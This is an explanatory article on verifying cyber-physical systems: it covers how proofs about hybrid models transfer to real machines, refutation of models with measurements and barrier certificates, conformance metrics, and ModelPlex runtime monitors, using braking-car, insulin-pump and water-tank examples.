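# Checking formal models of physical systems against data, and guaranteeing safety when components are learned

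## When a proof about a model holds for the physical system

A cyber-physical system is a physical process that software controls through sensors and actuators. Examples include cars with automatic emergency braking, factory robots, autopilots and insulin pumps. Testing shows how such a system behaved only in the situations tested. Since the early 1990s, a branch of computer science has tried to prove mathematically that a system will never do a specified harmful thing, whatever situation it meets. This work starts with a formal model, a mathematical description of the system precise enough for statements about all its possible behaviours. The usual model for machines that both compute and move is a hybrid system, which combines discrete steps (the controller decides to brake) with continuous change (the car slows down according to a differential equation).

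Verification means proving that a model has a stated property, while validation means checking that the model describes the real machine well enough for the purpose at hand. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) illustrates the difference with a bouncing ball. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, can prove that the ball never rises above the height from which it fell. If someone renames the input file from "bouncing-ball" to "car", the proof still succeeds, but it doesn't make any car safer because the model still describes a ball. Someone still has to show separately that the model is the right one for the physical system.

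### A car that has to stop

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 mph (22.4 metres per second) on a straight road towards a stationary lorry. The AA's *Drivers overestimate stopping distances* (2026) reproduces the table of typical stopping distances from the Highway Code, the official British guide for road users. At 50 mph, the table gives 15 metres travelled while the driver reacts and 38 metres while the car brakes, a total of 53 metres. A car braking at a constant rate b from speed v needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, so the braking distance implies that b is about 6.6 metres per second squared. The car takes about 0.67 seconds to cover the first 15 metres at constant speed, which gives the reaction delay T.

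Now suppose software drives the car. Every T seconds the controller checks the distance d to the lorry. It keeps the car at constant speed only if d is at least vT + v²/(2b), and otherwise it brakes to a standstill. The Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* has much the same rule for people, which is never to get closer to the vehicle in front than the overall stopping distance.

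The safety argument tracks the spare distance s = d − v²/(2b), which is the gap to the lorry minus the car's stopping distance. Suppose s ≥ 0 at the start. The rule lets the car cruise only if s is at least vT, and the car covers at most vT metres before the controller's next decision, so s is still at least zero at that point. While the car brakes, d shrinks at the rate v, and v²/(2b) shrinks at the rate v·b/b, which is also v, so s stays constant. If the car brakes harder than b, s grows. Since s never drops below zero, neither does d, and at worst the car stops at the lorry's bumper. Logicians call a condition like s ≥ 0, which remains true through every step of the system, an invariant.

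The argument holds for any speed, delay and braking rate, not just for the values 50 and 6.6, and for any number of decisions. Differential dynamic logic, which KeYmaera X uses, expresses such a claim as P → [α]Q, meaning that if P is true at the start, Q is true after every run of the system α. For the car, P is s ≥ 0 and Q is d ≥ 0. In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) proved a fuller version for two moving cars, using Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published set of distance rules for self-driving cars. In their worst case, the rear car accelerates at its maximum rate for the whole reaction time and then brakes at its weakest permitted rate, while the front car brakes at its strongest. Their invariant compares the two cars' stopping points, each with its own v²/(2b) term.

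Real brakes vary, so a useful model allows a range of braking rates, for example from 6.6 to 8. The model then has many possible traces. A trace is the sequence of values, here distance and speed, that a system produces or sensors record over time. The reachable set at a given moment contains every state the model allows at that moment. Two seconds after the brakes engage, this car can have travelled anywhere between 28.7 and 31.5 metres.

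*NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (2026) uses the usual definition of a safety property, which specifies that "something bad never happens". One way to verify such a property is to compute the reachable set for every time step and check that none overlaps the unsafe region, in this case the lorry.

What counts as unsafe has to be defined carefully. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) considers several definitions of safety for robots among moving obstacles. Under "passive safety", a robot is safe if it is standing still whenever a collision happens. A robot can meet that definition by stopping in the path of something that has no room left to brake, so the paper also proves a stricter version, which requires the robot to leave others enough space to avoid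 it. Because a robot that never moves satisfies most safety properties, the paper separately proves that the robot can still reach its goal.

### From the model to the road

If a proof shows that every trace a model allows is safe, then a real car is safe too, provided the model allows every trace the car can produce. This inference is mathematically trivial, but the proviso, called the transfer condition, is a claim about tyres, brake fluid and weather, which no theorem prover can establish. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) calls this inclusion of traces trace conformance, one of a family of conformance relations between system and model. For a property of the form "never enter this region", a weaker relation is enough, in which the model's reachable set contains the system's at each moment.

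When it rains, the wet tarmac halves the braking rate to 3.3, and the car needs 76 metres to brake from 50 mph. The controller still calculates with 6.6, so it may start to brake with only 38 metres left, in which case the car hits the lorry at about 35 mph. The proof is still correct, but it applies only if the brakes deliver at least b. On this road they do not, so the real trace lies outside the model.

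Halving the brakes in the model is a realistic assumption. The Highway Code's *Driving in adverse weather conditions (226 to 237)* gives stopping distances at least twice as long on wet roads as on dry ones, and up to ten times as long on ice or snow. Multiplying the whole 53 metres by these factors gives at least 106 metres in rain and up to 530 on ice. Halving the brakes in the model gives only 91 metres, because the reaction delay doesn't change. That delay is also an assumption, and Chalkdust's *Stopping distances in the Highway Code are wrong*, an article in a mathematics magazine, argues that the official figures are far too small, chiefly because they allow too little time for thinking. Its replacement formula gives 100 metres at 50 mph.

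The obvious repair is to set b to 3.3 in the model. The proof treats b as a symbol, so it doesn't have to be redone. The car now starts to brake 91 metres from an obstacle even on a sunny day, which is tolerable. Allowing for ice in the same way would require a gap of half a kilometre in all weathers, which buyers would not accept. Widening a model makes it cover more of reality but leaves the controller less freedom. A model that allows any behaviour covers every car, but nobody can prove anything useful about it. Lützow and colleagues therefore look for the smallest sets of deviations that still account for the measurements.

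The transfer condition is sufficient for safety but not necessary. The ball in Platzer's proof loses no speed when it bounces, unlike any real ball, so real traces fall outside the model from the first bounce. A real ball dropped from rest still never rises above its starting height. When real traces fall outside the model, the system may still be safe, but the proof is no longer a reason to think so.

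### What measurements can settle

Suppose a position sensor, accurate to within a metre, reports that the car has travelled 38 metres two seconds after the brakes engaged, as it would on the wet road. The model allows at most 31.5 metres, so this one trace refutes it. No finite number of observations can confirm the model, because even after a thousand stops inside the reachable set, the next could fall outside it with a different load, slope, tyre or temperature, and the possible combinations are infinite. Platzer (2018) states in *Verified Models & Verified Runtime Validation* that a proof covers infinitely many behaviours, which finite testing cannot do, but guarantees the actual machine's behaviour only as far as the machine fits the model.

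Halder and Bhattacharya (2014), in *Probabilistic Model Validation for Uncertain Nonlinear Systems*, report that several researchers consider "model validation" a misnomer for this reason and prefer "invalidation" or "falsification". The asymmetry comes from the word "every" in the claim, and also appears in pure mathematics. A barrier certificate is a function that serves as evidence of safety when it meets certain conditions at every state. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) notes that one state that breaks a condition is enough to reject a candidate.

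Any guarantee about the physical car therefore rests on the proof, the data and an assumption that goes beyond the data. Engineers may assume that the real braking rate never differs from the measured one by more than a stated amount, or that operating conditions stay the same. *Modeling and Simulation Based Engineering in the Context of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) bases its notion of validation on the second assumption, comparing the conditions under which a property was proved with those in the experiment, within set tolerances. Conditions inside the machine matter too. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, point out that in conventional practice even a minor modification, such as a supplier's replacement part or a software update, invalidates the affected models, so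 engineers must repeat the fitting and the validation.

A runtime monitor replaces part of the assumption with a check. The monitor is a program that compares observed behaviour with a stated condition while the machine runs. If it raises an alarm, a fallback controller takes over, which is simple enough that engineers have proved it safe in the model. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, stress that a physical system, unlike a program, cannot go back in time and try something else. The natural fallback for the braking car is to brake, but the proof that braking works assumes a deceleration of 6.6 m/s². If the monitor first detects the missing grip during the emergency stop, the alarm is correct but too late. Engineers must therefore still assume that the alarm will come early enough for the fallback to work. The Highway Code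 gives drivers on snow and ice a way to check early by hand, which is to choose a safe place, brake gently and find out whether the car responds.

Data can also be used to answer two different questions about a model. The logical question is whether the model allows any behaviour that would explain the measurements. If it doesn't, that answer is final, provided the sensors are as accurate as their makers claim. The statistical question is how likely the next observation is to fall within what the model allows, a probability called coverage.

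Suppose the braking model failed to cover one stop in a hundred. The chance that it would cover all of 300 independent stops is 0.99 to the power 300, about 5 per cent. A clean record of 300 stops is therefore decent evidence for coverage above 99 per cent, but it is also compatible with an unexplained stop every few hundred, which is still a concern on a busy road. The calculation also assumes that future stops come from the same mix of conditions as the recorded ones. If all 300 took place in July, they are poor evidence about November. This mismatch between the conditions of data collection and those of operation is called distribution shift.

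Engineers can try to answer either question using test data before the car goes on sale, or live data while it drives. Checking before sale leaves time for a redesign but covers only the conditions someone thought to test. Live checks apply to the road the car is actually on, though they may leave only a fraction of a second to act.

### Why learned components are harder

So far we have assumed that the controller knows the distance to the lorry. In a real car, some component has to work out that distance, often from camera images. It is usually a neural network, which is a learned component, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data and not from rules written by a programmer. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) observed that formal verification needs a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to prove, and that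 all three are hard to produce for systems that learn.

The property is the hardest part to specify, because no formula defines which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian. If one existed, engineers could use it in place of the network. Seshia and colleagues propose specifying the whole car's behaviour instead, for instance that it keeps a minimum distance from every object. This is sensible, and the braking rule above is a property of that kind. It applies to the closed loop, which is the whole cycle of sensing, deciding, acting and physical response. But a proof about the closed loop still needs an assumption about perception error, the difference between the true state and the state that the perception component reports. If the reported distance were never more than e metres too long, adding e to the required gap would make the proof hold. But no useful e exists for a network that may fail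 to detect the lorry at all.

The environment is not much easier to model, because nobody can list everything about a city street that might affect a camera image. If the model lets all these factors vary freely, most of the failures the verifier finds could never occur.

Size is another difficulty. Seshia and colleagues worried about networks with thousands of parameters, which is small by current standards. Even without a neural network, an optimised decision system can have too many cases to write out. Platzer estimates that an explicit model of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, would have had about half a trillion cases. Its verifiers therefore proved a general rule first and compared the system's decisions with it separately.

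Physical components tend to behave regularly between test points. If the brakes perform well at 40 mph and at 60, an engineer has good reason to expect the same at 50. An engineer cannot assume this regularity in a network, because a change to an image too slight for a person to notice can alter the label the network assigns. A network's errors depend on its particular inputs, so an error rate from a test set applies only to that set's mix of streets, light and weather. It also applies only to the version of the network that was tested, because retraining on new images can remove old errors and introduce others.

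*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) describes how a monitor can check a neural controller's decisions against a condition derived from a proved control rule, without inspecting the network. This works as long as the monitor has the true position and speed. If a neural network supplies the distance to a lorry and the monitor relies on the same value, the monitor will accept a wrong distance and everything the controller does because of it.

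## Refuting a model with measurements and measuring how far off it is

One reading of 38 metres was enough to refute the braking model, because the model had only one uncertain quantity and its reachable set was easy to calculate. Most models have several uncertain quantities, and a mismatch with the data may come from a wrong parameter, an outside disturbance or a noisy sensor. To refute such a model, engineers have to show that no combination of the values it allows could have produced the data, which they call model invalidation.

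The idea comes from robust control, which designs one controller to work for a whole family of systems. The family consists of a nominal model, an unknown perturbation Δ up to a stated size (representing behaviour the nominal model leaves out), and an unknown noise signal w of limited energy. *Model Invalidation* (Smith and Doyle, 1989) considers whether such a model could produce given experimental data. *Model Validation* (Smith and Doyle, 1992) seeks the smallest Δ and w that reproduce a recorded input and output exactly. If these exceed the stated limits, the data refute the model. For a large class of models, a computer can check this by solving a quadratic optimisation problem. The test makes assumptions only about the model, not about the physical system. Smith and Doyle worked with frequency-domain measurements, and mention that Poolla was investigating a discrete-time version.

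The sizes of Δ and w are useful even when the data do not refute the model. If engineers repeat the test while a machine operates, a slow rise in the perturbation needed to explain the data may indicate wear, and a sudden jump may indicate a failure. But the data alone do not show how much of a discrepancy is due to Δ and how much to w. Suppose the sensor in the braking car reports 32.5 metres after two seconds, a metre more than the model allows. The brakes may deliver 6.6 m/s² while the sensor reads a metre too far, or the sensor may be exact and the brakes deliver only 6.1 m/s². The weaker brakes need three more metres to stop the car, while the sensor error leaves the braking distance unchanged. Smith and Doyle note that engineers run many experiments to separate the two effects.

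### A refutation by hand

In an example that Halder and Bhattacharya take from the control theorist Stephen Prajna, a quantity x decays according to x' = −p·x³, where x' is its rate of change and p is an unknown constant between 0.5 and 2. Measurements put x between 0.85 and 0.95 at time 0, and between 0.55 and 0.65 at time 4. Can any allowed p, with any starting value in the first range, produce a value in the second range at time 4?

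This equation has a solution formula. The rate of change of 1/x² is −2x'/x³, which equals 2p, so 1/x² grows steadily and after four time units

1/x(4)² = 1/x(0)² + 8p.

The final value is largest when x starts as high as possible and decays as slowly as possible, with x(0) = 0.95 and p = 0.5. It is then 1/√(1/0.95² + 4), or about 0.44. According to the measurement, the final value is at least 0.55, so the data refute the model.

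The formula also shows that no error in the first measurement could explain the mismatch, because with p at 0.5 or above, x(4) stays below 1/√4 = 0.5 however large the starting value. Values of p between about 0.12 and 0.27 fit both measurements, so the data refute the equation only in combination with the stated range for p. An engineer who believes in the equation can make the model fit by extending the range down to 0.1, but the model then allows anything from 0.24 to 0.72 at time 4, where the original allowed only 0.24 to 0.44.

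### Barrier certificates when there is no formula

Most nonlinear equations have no solution formula, and simulation can't replace one, because a thousand runs may all miss the measured range while some untried combination of parameters would reach it. *Barrier Certificates for Nonlinear Model Validation* (Prajna, 2003) showed how to rule out all combinations at once, without solving the equation, by using the barrier certificates that the previous section introduced as evidence of safety. The same mathematics that proves no trace leads from the starting states to the unsafe region can prove that no trace leads from the first measurement to the second, which refutes the model.

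Anderson and Papachristodoulou (2009), in *On validation and invalidation of biological models*, state Prajna's conditions for a model x' = f(x, p). The certificate is a function B(x, p, t) of state, parameter and time such that

- B(x₂, p, t₂) − B(x₁, p, t₁) > 0 for every x₁ in the range measured at time t₁, every x₂ in the range measured at time t₂, and every allowed p;
- (∂B/∂x)·f(x, p) + ∂B/∂t ≤ 0 for every state, every allowed p and every time from t₁ to t₂.

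The expression in the second condition is the rate at which B changes along a trace of the model, so B never rises. By the first condition, a trace through both measurements would have to end with a higher B than it started with, so no such trace can exist.

For the decay model, we can use B = t − 1/x². Along any trace, B changes at the rate 1 − 2p, so it never increases when p is at least 0.5. But B is at most −1/0.95², about −1.1, at time 0 and at least 4 − 1/0.55², about 0.7, at time 4. The model is refuted because B would have to increase between these times.

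This B was easy to guess only because the solution formula was known. In general a computer has to find B, and Prajna's method searches only among polynomials. Both conditions then require certain polynomials never to be negative, which is very hard to test directly. A sum of squares, such as x² − 2x + 2 = (x − 1)² + 1, cannot be negative, and it is much easier to test whether a polynomial is a sum of squares. For the decay model, the search produced a polynomial of degree four in x, which Halder and Bhattacharya reproduce. Its value is at most 6.92 throughout the first measured range at time 0, and at least 7.2 throughout the second at time 4.

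Prajna (2005) explains in *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification* that the method does not require computing a reachable set and extends to hybrid systems. The numerical solvers introduce rounding errors, so a certificate that looks right may narrowly break a condition. In *Correct-By-Construction Barrier Certificate Synthesis*, Panja and Platzer (2025) therefore convert the computed numbers to exact fractions and check the result again.

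### What a surviving model has shown

If the search finds no certificate, the model may be consistent with the data, or a certificate may exist that is not a polynomial of the degree tried. Some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares, so the search can miss a valid certificate even at the right degree.

A model that fits the data from one experiment may still fail on the next. Anderson and Papachristodoulou give an example from biochemistry, using simulated data. An enzyme binds to a substance, forms an intermediate complex and releases a product, which then breaks down. They simulated the full reaction and fitted a common simplified model that leaves out the complex. The fit was good on nine data points. They then simulated a second experiment with more enzyme and faster binding, and let the simplified model's maximum reaction speed V take any value between 13 and 15, close to the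 fitted value of 14.9. Shortly after the start of the second experiment, the product concentration was between 0.40 and 0.45, and a barrier certificate proved that the simplified model could not reach that range.

One response is to check many models instead of relying on one. *Data-Driven Safety Verification using Barrier Certificates and Matrix Zonotopes* (2025) describes a method that looks for a single barrier certificate to prove the safety of every linear model consistent with the noisy data. These models include the true system if it is linear and the noise stays within its assumed limits. For nonlinear systems with polynomial equations, *Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems with Latent States and Polynomial Dynamics* (2025) samples models according to their probability given the data. A certificate that also passes on a fresh set of samples is valid for the unknown system with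 high probability, which is a weaker guarantee than one that covers every model.

### From yes or no to a distance

Every model of a physical system is slightly wrong, so engineers with accurate enough sensors could refute nearly all of them. But they often want to know how large the error is and whether a proof still holds despite it.

Halder and Bhattacharya run a model from many starting states and compare the distribution of its outputs with that of the measured outputs. They measure the error as the Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In one test, they compared a linear approximation of a nonlinear oscillator with data simulated from the oscillator itself. They tried nine starting distributions, from narrow to wide, and set a limit on the distance at each of 40 measurement times. The model stayed within the limit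 for all nine at the first three times, but for only five at each of the last thirty. The error was larger for wider starting distributions, as expected, because the linear approximation is accurate only near one point.

For individual traces, the obvious measure of error, the largest difference between model and system at any moment, works badly when the timing is slightly off. Suppose a model's output jumps from 0 to 1 at one second, and the real system makes the same jump 0.05 seconds later. The outputs differ by 1 during that delay, so the pointwise error is 1, the same as if the system had never jumped.

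Abbas, Mittelmann and Fainekos proposed a measure with separate tolerances for time and value. Two traces x and y are (τ, ε)-close if for every time t there is a time t′ less than τ away where y(t′) differs from x(t) by less than ε, and the same holds with x and y swapped. The late jump satisfies this definition for any τ above 0.05 and any ε above zero.

This definition ignores the order of events. If the model applies the brakes once for 0.04 seconds, and the real car taps them twice within the same 0.04 seconds, the two traces are still close for τ = 0.05. Deshmukh, Majumdar and Prabhu (2015), in *Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric*, use a stricter measure that preserves the order. It allows a retiming r, which stretches some parts of the time axis and compresses others without changing the order of any two moments. For a given retiming, one takes the larger of two numbers:

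- the largest time shift, |r(t) − t|;
- the largest remaining difference in value, |x(t) − y(r(t))|.

The Skorokhod distance is the smallest result over all retimings. For the late jump it is 0.05, because a shift of 0.05 seconds makes the values agree everywhere. For the braking example it is 1, because no retiming turns one application of the brakes into two. Since the distance combines seconds with other units, engineers first have to decide how large an error in value is as bad as a given delay.

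### Carrying a proof over to a close system

Deshmukh and colleagues prove that if one trace has a property and a second trace is within Skorokhod distance δ of it, the second has a slightly weaker version of that property. Limits on values loosen by an amount that depends on δ, and limits on the time between two events loosen by 2δ, because each event can shift by up to δ.

Suppose the distance between traces counts one second the same as one metre, and a proof shows that the model car always stays at least a metre from the lorry. If every real trace is within 0.3 of some trace of the model, the real car stays at least 0.7 metres away. If the model's brakes engage within 0.5 seconds of a detection, the real ones engage within 1.1 seconds. The braking rule in the previous section left no margin, since the model car could stop right at the lorry's bumper. If the real traces are only known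 to be within 0.3 of the model's, that proof does not rule out the real car ending up 30 centimetres inside the lorry.

It is hard to know that every real trace is close to the model. Deshmukh and colleagues search for inputs that make the outputs of two systems differ as much as possible. The largest distance they find is only a lower bound on the true maximum, because an untried input may give a larger one.

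In one experiment they tested a controller that keeps the ratio of air to fuel in a petrol engine at 14.7. The detailed model is too nonlinear for existing verification tools, so engineers had approximated it with polynomials. Before anyone can rely on a proof about the polynomial version, they need to know how far it departs from the detailed one. Deshmukh and colleagues counted a delay of 0.5 seconds as equal to an error of 10 per cent of the target ratio, and gave either one a distance of 1. With 700 simulations at each engine speed, they found these distances:

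| Engine speed (rpm) | Largest distance found |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.31 |
| 1,500 | 0.20 |
| 2,000 | 0.27 |

A distance of 0.31 means that the two ratios agree to within about 3 per cent of the target after a time shift of at most 0.16 seconds. If no input produced a larger distance, a property proved for the polynomial model with that much margin would also hold for the detailed model. The proof would still not cover a real engine, because the comparison was between two models.

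Small differences in software can also matter. In a second engine model, Deshmukh and colleagues changed only the numerical method by which the controller computes an integral. They set a tolerance of 1.0, and after 296 simulations they found an input that produced a distance of 1.04.

### An artificial pancreas compared with its design

An artificial pancreas measures the blood glucose of a person with type 1 diabetes, predicts it half an hour ahead and sets the rate of an insulin pump. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low glucose, and too little lets it rise. The right dose depends on meals, exercise and the patient's changing sensitivity to insulin, and no test before approval can fully reproduce these conditions. In *Toward Operational Safety Verification Via Hybrid Automata Mining Using I/O Traces*, Lamrani, Banerjee and Gupta (2020) therefore learn a model from a device's operating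 data and compare it with the approved design. Lamrani's dissertation, *Operational Safety Verification of AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), calls the goal operational safety, the assurance that a system behaves in the field as designed. Its examples of violations include Volkswagen's emissions software, which let cars pass official tests improperly.

The learned model is a hybrid automaton, a hybrid system written as a set of modes. Each mode has its own differential equations, and conditions called guards determine when the system switches modes. The approved design has three modes: a steady background dose, a "braking" mode that adjusts the dose to the glucose level, and a correction dose.

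The glucose readings and meal records came from a collaboration with the Mayo Clinic. The team had no measurements of insulin in the blood and tissue, so they simulated those values for one patient with an established diabetes simulator. From the combined traces they built the automaton in several steps:

1. An algorithm looked for abrupt changes in the data and cut the traces into 12 segments.
2. A clustering algorithm grouped similar switches between segments, which reduced the 12 candidate modes to three.
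3. A statistical fit recovered the dosing rule in each mode. For braking, it gave an insulin rate of 0.5G + 44.75, where G is the glucose level, exactly as in the design.
4. Polynomial regression supplied the differential equations for glucose and insulin, after the team dropped terms with little influence.
5. A further fit to the data at each switch supplied the guards.

Lamrani and colleagues then computed the reachable sets of the learned and approved automata. If the learned set contains the approved set and avoids dangerous glucose levels, they conclude that the device operates safely. If the learned set avoids dangerous levels but covers only part of the approved set, they consider the verdict uncertain, because either the device or the learning procedure may have caused the mismatch. If the learned set includes dangerous levels, they call the device unsafe only when the overlap with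 the dangerous region exceeds the learning procedure's error. For this patient, the two sets overlapped almost completely, and the team judged the difference too small to need investigation.

The paper proposes measuring the learned model's error on traces not used to fit it, but it gives no figure for the model's accuracy and leaves formal guarantees to future work. Without a reliable error bound, nobody can say which overlaps with the dangerous region count as unsafe. The abstract also mentions a scenario with a clear safety violation, but the evaluation does not describe it.

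The close agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks. The method assumes traces without noise, and simulated insulin values are much cleaner than a patient's sensor readings. The equations fitted to these values also partly describe the simulator rather than the patient. If the device never enters one of its modes during data collection, the learned automaton lacks that mode, and the manufacturer has to supply more traces to complete the comparison.

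## A water tank watched by monitors derived from its safety proof

The methods in the previous section compare a model with recorded data, usually after the machine has run. *ModelPlex*, a 2014 conference paper by Mitsch and Platzer, describes monitors that make the comparison in every control cycle while the machine is running, so that software can still step in when the model stops fitting. A theorem prover derives the monitors from the verified model, and they check the exact conditions the machine has to meet for the safety proof to apply. Mitsch and Platzer (2016) expanded the work into a journal article of the same name, which builds up its main example, a water tank with an inlet and an outlet, piece by piece. A controller reads the water level at intervals and sets the flow, and the tank must never overflow.

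### The tank as a hybrid program

Differential dynamic logic describes a hybrid system in a small programming language that includes differential equations. In the program for the tank, x is the level, m the capacity, f the flow into the tank (negative when it drains), t a clock and ε the longest time between two decisions. One control cycle consists of four statements, which run in this order:

1. f := ∗ gives the flow any value at all.
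2. ?(−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε) is a test, which discards every run in which the condition is false. The remaining flows range from draining one litre per second up to an inflow of (m − x)/ε.
3. t := 0 resets the clock.
4. The differential equations x′ = f and t′ = 1 change the level at rate f and the clock at rate 1. This can go on for any length of time, provided the level is not negative and the clock has not passed ε.

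A star at the end of the program repeats the cycle any number of times.

The program doesn't specify how the controller picks a flow within the allowed range. A real controller might fill the tank quickly or save pumping energy, and it might be a neural network. The proof covers any of these controllers as long as the flow it picks passes the test.

The safety claim has the form P → [α]Q from the first section:

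0 ≤ x ≤ m ∧ ε > 0 → [tank program] (0 ≤ x ≤ m)

A flow of at most (m − x)/ε, lasting at most ε, adds at most m − x, which is the space left in the tank. The level can't fall below zero because the differential equation has to stop there. This proves that 0 ≤ x ≤ m is an invariant. If the tank holds 10 litres, the level is 9 litres and the controller decides every half second, the largest allowed inflow is (10 − 9)/0.5, or 2 litres per second.

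### From all runs to some run

A useful monitor has to detect that the system is departing from the model while the invariant still holds. The safety condition itself would be easiest to monitor, but by the time 0 ≤ x ≤ m fails, the tank has already overflowed. For the braking car, an alarm based on the invariant s ≥ 0 would also come too late, because once the spare distance is negative, the modelled brakes can't stop the car in time.

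Differential dynamic logic has a second operator that makes this possible. The formula [α]P means that P is true after all runs of α, which is the kind of claim safety requires. The second operator, written ⟨α⟩P, means that P is true after at least one run. It can express whether an observation fits the model, because an observation fits if at least one run of the model would explain it.

Suppose the monitor has stored the last observed state, with values x, f and t, and now receives a new one, with values x⁺, f⁺ and t⁺. ModelPlex asks whether one run of the model can lead from the old state to the new one:

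⟨α⟩(x = x⁺ ∧ f = f⁺ ∧ t = t⁺)

Here α is the tank program without its final star, so it covers a single control cycle. Checking single cycles is enough because if one cycle of the model links each observed state to the next, the whole history is a run of the repeated program. Each check is model invalidation applied to the shortest possible stretch of data, two consecutive states.

A computer can't easily evaluate this formula during operation, since it would have to search through all flows and durations. ModelPlex therefore has a theorem prover try to prove the formula in advance. The attempt is bound to fail, because most pairs of states are not linked by any run. But each proof step removes a piece of the program, and whatever conditions remain at the end become the monitor. For the tank, the steps are:

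1. The assignment f := ∗ becomes "there is some flow F". The formula requires the final flow to be f⁺, and nothing later in the program changes the flow, so F has to be f⁺.
2. The test becomes −1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε.
3. After T seconds, the solution of the differential equation is x + f⁺T. The clock starts at zero and ends at t⁺, so T is t⁺ and the new level has to be x + f⁺t⁺.
4. The limits on level and clock have to hold at every moment of the cycle. An algorithm called quantifier elimination replaces "at every moment" with conditions on the two ends. For the tank this is easy to see, because the level moves in a straight line and is therefore lowest at one end.

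This leaves the following monitor:

−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε ∧ x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺ ∧ x ≥ 0 ∧ x⁺ ≥ 0 ∧ 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε

During operation, the computer only has to insert six numbers into the formula and compare. An engineer could write this formula by hand, but Mitsch and Platzer point out that mistakes are easy to make. Someone who sees t := 0 in the program might require t⁺ = 0, which is wrong because the clock keeps running afterwards. Someone else might check that the level is nonnegative at only one end of the cycle.

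The tank's model monitor contains 32 arithmetic, comparison and logical operators. In the 2014 evaluation, Mitsch and Platzer also derived monitors for earlier case studies. A monitor for the controller of an obstacle-avoiding robot has 121 operators, and one for the European Train Control System has 153. A monitor for a car that adapts to speed limits has 19,850, because the formula was too large for the software meant to simplify it.

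### Three checks in every cycle

The formula above is the model monitor, which compares each new reading with the previous one. Suppose the level is 9 litres and the controller commands an inflow of 1.5 litres per second. Half a second later the level should be 9.75 litres, so that reading passes. A reading of 9.9 litres fails, even though the tank has not overflowed and the invariant still holds.

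A flow of 1.8 litres per second would have produced that reading. The model would have allowed that flow, but the controller ordered 1.5, so something other than the controller has added water. If the inlet always lets through 0.3 litres per second more than ordered, the next decision could make the tank overflow. At 9.9 litres, the rule allows an inflow of 0.2 litres per second, but the real inflow would be 0.5. Half a second later, the total would be 10.15 litres, which exceeds the tank's 10-litre capacity.

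The controller monitor checks each command against the controller part of the model before the command reaches the valves. When the level is 9, a command for 2.5 litres per second fails the check because the limit is 2. Following it for half a second would have raised the level to 10.25. The valves have not yet acted on the command, so the software simply replaces it with a safe one.

With only these two monitors, a physical deviation could still cause an overflow before anyone detects it. The prediction monitor therefore checks whether a command would be safe even if the physics departs from the model by a limited amount. It replaces the equation x′ = f with the range f − δ ≤ x′ ≤ f + δ, where δ is the largest deviation the engineers expect, and requires the invariant to hold after all runs of this looser model for up to ε. In the worst case the tank gains (f + δ)ε litres, so the command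 has to satisfy

f ≤ (m − x)/ε − δ.

If the real flow may differ from the ordered flow by up to 0.5, the largest safe order at level 9 is 1.5 instead of 2. The order of 1.5 that led to the reading of 9.9 is within this limit. The actual deviation was 0.3, less than the allowed 0.5, so the tank was never in danger during that cycle. The model monitor's alarm was still correct, because the exact model no longer described the tank.

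With this margin, the last quarter of a litre serves only as a buffer, because the allowed inflow drops to zero at 9.75 litres and the controller has to drain the tank above that level.

### What the theorem guarantees

Mitsch and Platzer prove that the observed system is safe under four conditions:

- someone has proved that every run of the model is safe;
- the system started in a state that meets the proof's initial assumptions;
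- quantities the monitor doesn't track have not changed;
- every pair of consecutive observed states so far has passed the model monitor.

The current state then meets the safety condition. A second theorem shows that if the invariant holds and a command passes the controller monitor, the verified controller could have issued the same command. A third shows that a command that passes the prediction monitor preserves the invariant in every state that the disturbed physics can reach before the next check. It also assumes that checks are at most ε apart and that the real rate of change stays within δ of the model's.

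The theorem about the model monitor applies only to observed states. Between two readings, a surge could fill the tank to the brim within a quarter of a second and spill some water, and a faulty outlet could then drain it to 9.75 litres by the next reading. This cycle would pass the monitor. Only a limit on how fast the level can change rules it out. Mitsch and Platzer write that unbounded deviation between samples "just is unsafe, no matter how hard a controller tries".

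The main objection to the method is that δ is an assumption about pipes and valves that monitoring cannot prove, because each reading gives only the average deviation over the past half second. Better evidence for δ comes from outside the data, such as an inlet pipe too narrow to carry more than a certain flow.

The data can at least refute the bound, but perhaps not in time to prevent an overflow. Suppose the level is 9 and the controller orders the full 1.5 that the prediction monitor allows. Any deviation above 0.5 that lasts the whole cycle then makes the tank overflow, so the overflow is the first evidence that the bound is wrong. If the controller had ordered only 0.5, a deviation of 0.6 would have produced a reading of 9.55, and the engineers would have learned that their bound was wrong while the tank still had plenty of room. A controller that often operates well inside its limits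 therefore gives engineers a chance to discover a bad bound before it causes an accident.

### Fallback controllers and the physics they assume

ModelPlex builds on an older design called the Simplex architecture. An unverified, high-performance controller runs the machine until its next command could lead to danger, and then a switch hands control to a verified fallback. Engineers can then improve or replace the unverified controller without repeating the safety proof. The flight control software of the Boeing 777 follows the same idea, with a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one.

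Mitsch and Platzer (2014) describe ModelPlex in their conference slides as "Simplex for Models". In Simplex designs, the switch mostly checks the controller for missed deadlines and forbidden commands. According to their paper, related designs that derive switching rules from a model assume that the machine behaves as the model predicts. ModelPlex checks this assumption too. It derives the switching conditions by proof and uses the same logic to verify the fallback.

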